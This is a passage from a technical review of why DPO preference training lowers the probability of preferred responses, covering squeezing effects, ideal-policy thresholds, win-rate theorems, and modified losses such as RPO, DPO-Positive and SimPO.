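The argument depends on two conditions. First, the pushes in other contexts lower C in $o$ mainly if the most probable token in those contexts is also A. Second, winners' pushes also carry over, and pushing D up in $u$ would raise C in $o$ by exactly as much as pushing D down lowers it, so squeezing occurs only if the losers' pushes are stronger overall. They can be, because a push-up weakens as its token becomes probable, whereas a push-down stays near full strength as its token becomes rare.

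Ren argues that positive pushes spread probability over many tokens, while negative pushes keep adding it to the same few. The test uses a model that predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary has 16 tokens, the input features are random and fixed, and the positive and negative training sequences are random and equally long. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding negative sequences at the same learning rate made them more peaked.

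This is evidence that paired pushes need not cancel over many steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of squeezing, because some tokens in random sequences appear more often as positives than as negatives by chance. Those tokens would gain probability even without squeezing.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland studied which responses gain probability by training Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses not in the training pairs, including paraphrases of the winner and loser, answers to other questions, and scrambled words.

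During DPO after SFT, nearly all the tracked text became less probable. The winner fell more slowly than its paraphrases, as expected if only the winner is pushed up directly, and the loser fell faster than its own paraphrases. The winner's paraphrases also fell more slowly than the loser's, so the pushes carry over to similar text in the right direction.

The scrambled text's loss of probability is harder to explain by similarity, because the text resembles neither response. Its probability fell much faster during DPO than during SFT at a similar learning rate. Ren takes this as a sign that the push-down affects the whole distribution.

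The model's top choices became more likely during DPO. At each position, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the winner's preceding tokens and recorded its most likely next token. The log-probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, a larger gain than SFT had given the winner (−130 to −90). The thesis reports a similar rise when random words replace the winner's tokens as the context.

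Each token in the top-choice sequence is chosen to follow the winner's text, not the tokens chosen before it, so the sequence is not a response that the model would write and may not even be grammatical. The rise in its probability means that the model's next-token predictions have become much more peaked. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. Peaked predictions can be good or bad, depending on what the model already favoured.

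They also tested whether the effect is stronger when the losers are improbable. They included the losers in the SFT stage, which made them more probable before DPO began. During DPO, the probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and the probability of the top-choice sequence rose more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. This experiment supports the account better than the curves alone, although SFT on the losers changes more than their probability.

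### Is a rare loser pushed harder?

*3D-Properties* offers another reason why rare losers might dominate training. It treats the probabilities of the winner and loser as the quantities being adjusted and calculates the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_l}$$

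The numerators have the same size, so the ratio of the slopes depends only on the two probabilities. If the winner has probability 0.1 and the loser 0.001, the loss is 100 times steeper in the loser's probability than in the winner's. When $\beta$ is below 1 and the loser's probability approaches zero, the loser's slope goes to infinity and the winner's goes to zero. The paper concludes that DPO gradually stops influencing the winner's probability and only lowers the loser's.

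The formulas are correct, but training adjusts parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly, and a rare output's probability barely responds to them. In a softmax, the slope of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this by $1/p$ leaves $1-p$, which cannot exceed 1. Leaving out the shared numerator, a loser at 0.05 has a slope of 20 with respect to its probability and 0.95 with respect to its logit. At 0.0001, the slopes are 10,000 and 0.9999.

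The same cancellation happens for every parameter, since the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The result is the ordinary DPO gradient, in which winner and loser have equal weight. The winner's slope goes to zero only because that shared weight does, and the weight shrinks the loser's parameter gradient too. A rare loser can still have the larger gradient, but the $1/p$ ratio doesn't measure how much larger it is or whether the two gradients align.

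The paper's simulation has 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, of which 4 serve as winners, 4 serve as losers, and 2 never appear in the pairs. A three-layer neural network outputs the probabilities. In the main run, each winner and loser starts with a probability of 0.12. The winners' probabilities fall late in training, and the lost probability goes to the two unseen responses. The winners could not have fallen if each prompt had separate logits, so the late decline depends on the network's shared parameters, which the probability slopes do not account for.

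Other runs imitate off-policy data by starting winners, losers or both at 0.02 instead of 0.12. The problems were mildest when both started at 0.12. In that case, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability reached the unseen responses. The paper describes the simulation as a deliberately exaggerated version of what happens in language models. In its tests of real models on math problems and instruction following, DPO also worked better with on-policy pairs.

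That result fits the squeezing account, since an on-policy loser is text the model was fairly likely to write. But on-policy sampling doesn't guarantee that the winner's probability rises. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models wrote both responses themselves, and the winners still became less likely.

The two explanations differ over where the lost probability goes. *3D-Properties* predicts that it scatters at random over unseen responses, whereas squeezing concentrates it on outputs that were already likely. In the simulation's main run, the unseen responses started out least likely, so their gain doesn't look like squeezing. But there were only ten responses, and both winners and losers fell, so the unseen responses had to gain. The rising probability of the top-choice sequence in Ren and Sutherland's experiments is better evidence about language models, and it favours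 concentration.

### Losers that are already improbable

DPO's weighting gives only limited protection against the effects of pushing down an already improbable loser. The weight depends on the margin relative to the reference policy, so a pair whose loser was improbable from the start still begins training with a weight of one half, like every other pair.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, target these "easy negatives" in vision-language models, which answer in text about an image. They multiply the loser's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a cooling weight:

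$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_l - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell_l$ is the loser's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which a loser counts as easy, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes. The weight applies to the loser's term but not the winner's, and it depends on the loser's probability under the current model, so it is near zero for an easy loser even at the first training step.

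They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is much larger than the models in the other experiments here, and averaged each score over five runs.

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | COCO captions (BLEU-4) | MMMU accuracy | MMBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 31.2 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT | 136.5 | 35.2 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 33.5 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Cooling-weighted DPO | 142.6 | 39.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

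CIDEr and BLEU-4 measure how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and MMMU and MMBench test how well a model answers questions about images. Plain DPO did worse than SFT on three of the four measures, while the cooled version did best on all of them. The cooled version also has a modified SFT stage, so the table alone can't show that the cooling weight caused the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to it based on their ablations. These task scores suggest that pushing down easy negatives does harm, but they don't show that it does so by lowering the winner's probability.

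### Separating the two halves of the update

A log-probability curve shows the combined effect of pushing the winner up and the loser down. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure each effect separately without removing either part of the loss from training. They first collect the fully trained model's responses to held-out prompts. Then, at each earlier checkpoint, they compute the inner product between the gradient that would make those responses more probable and the gradient of the winner's or loser's part of the loss. If this score is positive, that part is moving the model towards its final responses. The scores matched the actual effect of single training steps almost perfectly.

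They first applied the method to training that only lowers the probability of responses, which developers use to make a model forget particular data. The scores stayed positive throughout, so lowering probabilities alone can steer a model towards consistent new answers, as squeezing would suggest.

With DPO, by contrast, the winner's part accounted for most of the movement of Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback, towards its final answers to similar prompts, and the loser's part had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from another dataset, the winner's part at first moved the model towards its final answers while the loser's part moved it away, and later these effects reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the loser's part moved the model towards its final answers only late in training.

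Wang and colleagues warn against using a single squeezing step to explain a whole DPO run, and their results justify the warning. The final answers came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token each time. Steady squeezing into likely outputs should have favoured those answers from the start, but on unfamiliar prompts the effect appeared late. This delay is compatible with squeezing that strengthens as losers become less probable. However, the method tracks the model's final answers, not the winners in the training pairs, so it can't show which half of the update lowers a winner's probability.

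### Limiting the growth of the top output

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, approach the effect through curvature, the rate at which a slope changes. Like Ren and Sutherland's proof, their analysis holds the hidden embedding fixed. It follows the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts everything on the trained output. Splitting the residual into independent directions gives each one a simple rule under a push-down:

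$$e_k \;\to\; (1 + c\,\lambda_k)\, e_k$$

The constant $c$ is the step size times the squared length of the embedding, and $\lambda_k$ is the curvature of the loss along direction $k$. The residual grows fastest along the direction where the curvature is highest. In the example with A, B, C and D, that direction mainly separates the two most likely tokens, A and B, so pushing D down quickly widens the gap between them.

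Luo and colleagues' remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes the gradient at a point shifted slightly from the current parameters. The shift adds a term in $\lambda_k^2$ to the rule, which affects the high-curvature directions most. The usual shift towards higher loss helps when pushing a response up but makes squeezing worse when pushing one down, so the shift must then go the other way. They shift only the output layer, which adds almost no computation.

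A three-class simulation first trained a model on class 0 and then pushed down the probability of class 1. The probability of class 2 also fell, and only that of class 0 rose, as in the table's first result. SAM with the reversed shift suppressed this effect, while SAM with the usual shift made it worse.

They then compared DPO with and without the method on two models. They trained GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of judgments on answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on the TL;DR summaries. In both models, the method raised the winners' probability, slowed the fall in the losers' probability and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability.

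Luo and colleagues treat the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon. The single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues count against that, because the winner's probability fell even though the pushes on the winner and loser shared a context and their squeezing effects cancelled. In longer responses, the winner's probability recovered when the most likely output stopped gaining probability, which suggests that squeezing contributes to the fall. But the method that produced this result changes the push on the winner as well as the push on the loser, so the comparison can't show how much of the recovery comes from reduced squeezing.

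## Is a falling winner always a fault?

The KL-penalised objective behind DPO has an exact solution, so one can work out how each winner's probability would change under an ideal policy. In many cases it would fall.

### The reward a response must exceed

DPO's formula for the reward, rearranged, gives each response's implicit reward under the ideal policy:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

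A response therefore gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$. This threshold depends on every response the reference policy might write, so having a higher reward than one particular rejected response does not guarantee a gain.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $\beta$ is 1, and the data compare only two of them.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal probability | Implicit reward |
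|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.20 | 1 | 0.105 | −0.64 |
| Loser | 0.20 | 0 | 0.039 | −1.64 |
| Third response | 0.60 | 2 | 0.856 | +0.36 |

Here $Z$ is $0.2e + 0.2 + 0.6e^2$, or about 5.18, so the threshold is 1.64, which is above the winner's reward of 1. The ideal policy nearly halves the winner's probability in favour of the third response, because the winner is only the better of two poor responses.

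Another policy could leave the third response at 0.60 and raise the winner to 0.29 by taking probability from the loser. Its margin is also 1, so it has the same DPO loss as the ideal policy. But it scores 1.45 on the KL-penalised objective, compared with 1.64 for the ideal policy and 1.40 for the reference policy.

If the third response's reward is −1 instead of 2 and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to −0.04 and the winner's probability should rise to 0.56. The loser's probability should also rise slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21. The winner beats the loser equally often in both cases, so no number of judgments on this pair can show whether the winner's probability should rise or fall.

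The threshold also depends on $\beta$. It is never below the average reward under the reference policy, which is 1.4 in the original example. It stays close to that average when $\beta$ is large and approaches the highest available reward as $\beta$ shrinks. In the same example, it is 1.95 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

A rough model shows how few responses can exceed the threshold when $\beta$ is small. If the rewards of sampled responses follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the threshold is $\mu + s^2/(2\beta)$. The better of two random samples has an average reward of $\mu + 0.56s$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is $\mu + 0.5$, so the winner's average reward is just above it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, and only about one sample in 3.5 million exceeds it.

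These figures are not a forecast, because real rewards are unlikely to have such regular tails and training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Still, a small $\beta$ in the objective favours a policy concentrated on the very best responses, and most winners are not among them.

The fact that a winner's probability should fall doesn't explain why training lowers it. If each response in the example had its own logit, training on only the winner and loser until the margin reached 1 would raise the winner's probability to 0.31, about three times its ideal value. The pair contains no information about the third response. When a real network lowers such a winner's probability, the cause is its shared parameters. These might carry over what the network has learned from other pairs about better answers, but they might equally move probability to a worse response.

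### Averages under the reference policy

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues defend the falling curves with a more general argument. They take the average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference policy and rewrite it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

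At the start of training the two policies are identical and both sides are zero. Once the policy has changed, the KL divergence is positive, so the average implicit reward must be negative. In the example, the three implicit rewards, weighted by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, average −0.24. (This divergence averages over the reference policy, whereas the penalty in the training objective averages over the trained one.)

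Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this forces down only the average over the reference policy's samples, not necessarily the likelihood of the preferred responses. But they note that the reference policy is commonly fine-tuned on the preferred responses first. If it then generates similar responses, that average covers responses like the preferred ones, and it has to fall. They conclude that the likelihood of the preferred response should decrease during DPO.

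The extension depends on how well SFT has worked. If $p_w$ is the distribution that the winners come from, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The first term measures how far the reference policy still is from the winners' distribution. If SFT has matched that distribution exactly, the term is zero and the winners' average log-probability cannot rise. Otherwise, it can rise by up to the value of the term.

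The argument also concerns fresh samples, whereas many of the published curves track winners from the training data. A typical dataset has one winner per prompt. If $p_w$ puts all its weight on that text, the first term is the text's negative log-probability under the reference policy, which can easily be 250. The training winner's log-probability then has plenty of room to rise, and the identity does not force it down.

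A more basic weakness is that the identity holds for every changed policy, good or bad. For example, a policy could give the three responses in the example probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, with the 0.90 on the worst response. Its average implicit reward under the reference is −1.47, a larger fall than the ideal policy's. Adding random noise to a model's weights would also lower the average. So a falling average is not evidence that training is moving towards the optimum.

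In the Pythia 2.8B runs that accompany the argument, the winners' implicit reward fell after SFT. Without SFT, it stayed above zero, and the average implicit reward showed little discernible trend. Rafailov and colleagues tested a related method, Contrastive Preference Learning, on a robot bin-picking task, and implicit rewards rose when training skipped SFT.

These runs fit the formula with $p_w$. A model that has never trained on the winners is far from their distribution, so their probability has room to rise. But SFT also changes how peaked the predictions are and how large the gradients are, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Winners can also lose probability without SFT, as Razin and colleagues observed in single-prompt training.

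Some later work overstates the argument. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes pushing the loser's probability down less, credits Rafailov and colleagues with showing that DPO "inevitably lowers" the likelihood of the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues' own run without SFT contradicts this, as does the Mistral-7B run in which Tajwar and colleagues saw winners become more probable.

### Where the lost probability can go

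Neither the identity nor the pairwise loss limits which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues note that when the reference policy has been fine-tuned on the winners, DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause over-fitting. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly warns that lowering the probability of both responses in a pair may make out-of-distribution text (text unlike anything in the training data) more likely.

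*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs an extreme case, again with three responses, in which the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose a policy differs from the ideal one only in that the implicit rewards of the first two responses are lower by the same tiny amount. The margin between them is still exactly right, and their implicit rewards are almost right, but the probability they lose has to go to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence becomes infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity. With $\beta$ at 1, an error of 0.01 in the two implicit rewards moves about 1% of the probability, which is enough to make the divergence infinite.

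A language model's softmax gives every text some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. The example still matters for the defence of falling winners, because both labelled responses end up below their ideal probabilities with no change in the DPO loss.

The defence also assumes that DPO moves towards the ideal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) questions this with an example in which the policy cannot represent every set of rewards. Even with unlimited data, a policy that exactly minimises the DPO loss can then be bad. The result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. DPO learns the desired ordering if comparisons of the first two responses greatly outnumber the others, but it may not with other frequencies.

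The paper calls this failure more extreme than likelihood displacement, in which the gap between winner and loser is still supposed to grow. Large networks have far more freedom than the example, but they also can't adjust the probability of every text independently.

### How often a response wins

If the data compare a response with several others, its record against all of them matters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* turns this into a theorem about one training step. The true winning rate of a response, $P_w(y)$, is the chance that it beats an opponent drawn from those the data pair it with. The implied winning rate, $P_{w,\theta}(y)$, is the same average computed from the model's current implicit rewards. The theorem states that the response's probability rises if the true rate is higher than the implied one, falls if it is lower, and stays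 put if they are equal. The change in implicit reward is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r_\theta(y) \approx 2\alpha\, \big(P_w(y) - P_{w,\theta}(y)\big)\, p(y)\, \|\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(y)\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p(y)$ is how often the response occurs in the data.

When training starts, all implicit rewards are zero, so the implied win rate is one half. A response's probability should therefore rise at first only if the response wins more than half of its comparisons. Whether the winner in the first example does so depends on its opponents.

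| Opponents of the winner | True winning rate | Effect of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| The loser only | 0.73 | Rises |
| The loser and the third response, equally often | 0.50 | No change |
| Drawn from the reference policy (the third response three times as often) | 0.38 | Falls |

Only the last row matches the ideal policy in direction. Later in training, a response's probability can fall even though it wins most of its comparisons, because the model's implied win rate for it may already be higher than its actual win rate. For example, if the response wins 73% of the time and the implied rate is 80%, a training step lowers its probability.

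The theorem explains how a good response can properly lose probability, but it does not explain the falling curves usually seen in training. The same paper proves a version for finite datasets, which replaces the true win rate with the share of comparisons the response won in the data. A winner that appears in only one pair therefore has a win rate of 100%. The implied win rate is always below 100%, so the theorem predicts that such a winner's probability rises at every step.

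Falls in the winner's probability on ordinary preference data must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out. The theorem covers a single gradient step and drops terms of order $\alpha^2$. More importantly, its proof keeps only each response's own gradient and omits the inner products between the gradients of different responses. These inner products are what allow an update that lowers the loser's probability to lower the winner's too. Omitting them implies that the probabilities of responses absent from the data don't change at all, which cannot hold in general because probabilities must sum to one.

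The paper's experiment shows this limit. It used 64 prompts with pairs that GPT-4o had generated and judged. When the researchers applied each pair's gradient separately, the winner became more probable and the loser less, as predicted. When they applied one step on all the pairs together, many winners became less probable. The winning rate thus indicates whether a response's probability should rise or fall to match the judgments, but the actual change also depends on the network's shared parameters.

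### Winner likelihood and the quality of answers

Developers care less about matching a theoretical ideal policy than about whether models write better answers when winners stay probable. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using two instruction-tuned Cohere models, Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and on a private set of more than 100,000 pairs, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, and tried six settings of each method's main hyperparameter. During training, they tracked the average log-probability per token of winners and losers in held-out pairs.

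The models answered 433 varied prompts as a test of quality. A private reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the logistic function turned the difference between the two scores into a probability of winning.

That probability was often highest at a moderate winner likelihood. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship with about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but a reduction of about a quarter is substantial. The best checkpoints did not combine the highest likelihood for winners with the lowest for losers. Under DPO and IPO, very large margins were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps. Answer length did not explain the pattern, since its correlation with winner likelihood was weak and not statistically significant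 for either model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a somewhat lower winner likelihood to greater diversity. Runs with lower winner likelihood produced more varied text across prompts. They also measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first and later fell, and answer quality often peaked when entropy did.

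They interpret the early rise in entropy as the winner's tokens losing some of their lead to reasonable alternatives, and the later fall as a sign that other tokens had overtaken them and begun to dominate. With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' total probability fell. This combination makes output more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer.

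Factual questions gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of short questions with known answers, models that assigned higher likelihood to the winning responses scored better. The trend was similar when GPT-4o judged the answers in place of the usual word-overlap score.

The study compares checkpoints from runs that also differ in loss, hyperparameters and training time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood. It is good evidence that high winner likelihood doesn't guarantee good answers, and weaker evidence that lowering that likelihood improves them. Other models are expected to behave similarly because their architectures are similar, but this wasn't tested. When Shi and colleagues added a reward for the winner's log-probability, quality changed little in the cases where the likelihood stayed almost unchanged.

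Pipano and colleagues later tested a loss designed to resist displacement. It reduced the fall in winners' probability and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. Its clearer advantage was robustness to over-optimisation, the decline in quality that can occur when training pushes a loss too far. If every fall in a winner's probability were harmful, we would expect reducing it to bring a larger gain at ordinary amounts of training. The main evaluation covers a single model and dataset, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is unknown.

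The drop in total log-probability is also a crude measure of harm, because it doesn't show how the drop is spread across tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of likelihood displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Suppose the log-probability of a 200-token winner falls by 20. If the drop is spread evenly, each token becomes about 10% less likely, and a reader would hardly notice. If it all falls on one token, that token becomes about half a billion times less likely, and the model will practically never write it in that position. The effect on quality then depends on whether the token is an optional adverb or the answer to the question.

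### Samples and demonstrations

Many winners are one of a vast number of acceptable responses. A developer who samples two summaries and keeps the better one doesn't care about its exact wording. The probability of that exact text is negligible before and after training, and a fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good summaries. The bell-curve example applies most directly here, because both responses come from the model itself and the winner may be only slightly better than average. The fall becomes damaging when the total probability of good responses also drops, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues where models refused fewer harmful requests.

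Mathematics is different, at least if correctness is all that counts. Let a correct solution earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the reference policy solve the problem with probability $q$. Then

$$Z = q\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - q)$$

$Z$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so the threshold $\beta \log Z$ lies between 0 and 1. This means every correct solution should gain probability and every wrong one should lose it. With $q = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy makes each correct solution 1.34 times as probable and each wrong one about half as probable, which raises the success rate to 80%. The average implicit reward under the reference still falls by 0.11, even though every correct solution has become more probable. The expected-KL argument therefore does not justify accepting falling winners in this setting.

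By this standard, the correct solutions that lost probability when Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K were moving away from the ideal. Accuracy still rose, which is possible because it depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, and one correct solution can become less likely while another becomes more likely.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues cite that study among several as evidence that DPO tends to degrade performance on mathematics and reasoning. "Degrade" is too strong for the GSM8K run, but their explanation is sensible. Few responses to a mathematics or reasoning problem are correct, so any probability a correct response loses is more likely to go to an incorrect one than it would be in open conversation.

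The same reasoning applies to code if the reward depends on passing a test suite. It is weaker when the reward includes more than correctness, because a correct but clumsy program can then fall below the threshold if the model often writes elegant ones.

The reward of an answer from a much stronger model is also likely to exceed the threshold, because the answer is better than almost anything the reference policy writes. A fall in its probability would then be a fault, but even the ideal rise wouldn't make the model reproduce it. If the answer starts with a log-probability of −250 and its reward exceeds the threshold by 2, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 its log-probability should rise by 20, to −230, which is still far too low for the model to write that exact text. A developer who wants close imitation needs SFT.

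The winner's quality matters a lot even when training doesn't make the model copy it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) kept the loser at the lowest quality and varied the winner, and performance rose with the winner's quality on every benchmark. With the best winner fixed, changing the loser's quality had no consistent effect on performance. The experiment didn't vary how probable the winner remained, so it doesn't show that a good winner must keep a high probability to be useful.

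Training on better winners can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used a reward model to choose the best response from each original winner in UltraFeedback and 16 sampled responses, made that response the new winner, and repeated the process with the improved policy. After two rounds, the same reward model preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a model trained on the original data on 58.6% of held-out prompts. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.5% to 77.0%, and the score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. The paper finds no consistent sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, but the 7.6-point drop on IFEval is hard to dismiss as a minor fluctuation.

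## Which changes to the loss or the data keep the winner's probability up?

Most of the losses proposed as replacements for DPO weight the winner's gradient more heavily than the loser's, although the papers describe this in different terms. Other methods give each response its own level, or change how training uses the pairs.

### The ratio between the two weights

A DPO step on one pair gives the winner's gradient $a$ and the loser's gradient $b$ equal and opposite weights. Yuan and colleagues extend their analysis to losses with a winner weight $d_w$ and a loser weight $d_l$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by

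$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \|a\|^2 - d_l \langle a, b \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \langle a, b \rangle - d_l \|b\|^2\big)$$

The winner's probability rises if $\langle a, b \rangle$ is below $(d_w/d_l)\,\|a\|^2$, and the loser's falls if $\langle a, b \rangle$ is below $(d_l/d_w)\,\|b\|^2$. Increasing the winner's weight $d_w$ relative to the loser's weight $d_l$ therefore makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

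The gradients $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, for which DPO lowered the probability of both responses, show how much the ratio matters. Their inner product is 3, and their squared norms are 2 and 5. The loser's weight is 1 throughout the table.

| Winner's weight | Winner's change | Loser's change | Margin's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 1.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
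| 3 | +3 | +4 | −1 |

The winner rises and the loser falls only if the ratio is between 1.5 and 1.67. In general, when the inner product is positive, this range runs from $\langle a,b\rangle/\|a\|^2$ to $\|b\|^2/\langle a,b\rangle$. It is empty only if the gradients are parallel, but it narrows as they align. At a cosine of 0.5, the top of the range is four times the bottom, and at 0.95 it is about 1.1 times the bottom.

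The last row shows a risk of overcorrecting. A small step never shrinks the pair's own margin when the winner and loser have equal weights, but it can when the weights are unequal, because the loser's log-probability may rise more than the winner's.

The ratio $\|b\|/\|a\|$ always lies inside the range, so Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting:

$$\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}$$

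They offer this as a possible design. It would require computing the two gradients of each pair separately, whereas ordinary training computes only a weighted sum of the gradients over the whole batch.

### Rewarding the winner's own probability

An anchor term raises the winner's weight by adding its log-probability to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

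This is the form of regularized preference optimization (RPO), which Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The iterative reasoning method of Pang and colleagues uses the same form but divides the anchor by the winner's length. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues designed for machine translation, also drops the reference policy from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

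With an anchor, lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount $c$ no longer leaves the loss unchanged. It raises the loss by $\lambda c$. The ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}$$

and it grows during training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 1.2 at the start, 3.1 when the margin reaches 30 and about 41 at a margin of 60. Training therefore turns gradually into SFT on the winners as the pairs separate. The loser can then rise along with the winner, but if it rises far enough to shrink the margin, its weight recovers.

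Pang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an anchor can improve outputs. After one round of training on their GSM8K pairs, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the anchor, compared with 61.8% under plain DPO and 63.5% after SFT on the dataset's own worked solutions. The anchor also reversed the fall in the winners' log-probability. Pang and colleagues were testing their own method, on a model from 2023, but the two DPO runs differ in little besides the anchor.

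Groups that didn't propose the anchor have also tested it. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Shi and colleagues found that answer quality changed little when the anchor hardly moved the winner's likelihood.

The anchor needs a well-chosen $\lambda$ and a winner worth imitating, such as a correct proof. If the winner is only the better of two poor answers, optimising the KL-penalised objective may require lowering its probability, and the anchor works against this. Guo and colleagues similarly object that added supervised signals may compromise the original purpose of alignment.

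DPO-Positive, from the *Smaug* paper by Pal and colleagues, limits the anchor to winners that have already lost probability. Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-ratios of winner and loser, meaning the log-probability under the policy minus that under the reference policy. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_w - \ell_l - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

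While the winner is at least as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that level, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)\,\ell_w - \ell_l$, so the ratio of the winner's weight to the loser's jumps from 1 to $1 + \lambda$.

The winner's likelihood can still decrease under this penalty, although *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes the penalty as preventing that. If $\lambda$ is 5 and the winner is already below its reference level, the winner's log-probability can fall by another 1 while the loser's falls by 6, and the loss stays the same. The loser has to fall much further than under DPO to offset the winner's fall. When Yuan and colleagues trained with DPO-Positive on TL;DR, the winners' likelihoods did rise. Their curves record only likelihoods, so the evidence for better outputs comes from Pal and colleagues, who proposed the method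 and reported better benchmark results than with DPO.

### Weakening the push on the loser

One can also raise the ratio by reducing the loser's weight. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, does this when the loser is the longer response. It replaces each log-probability with its average per token, drops the reference policy and asks for a gap of at least $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

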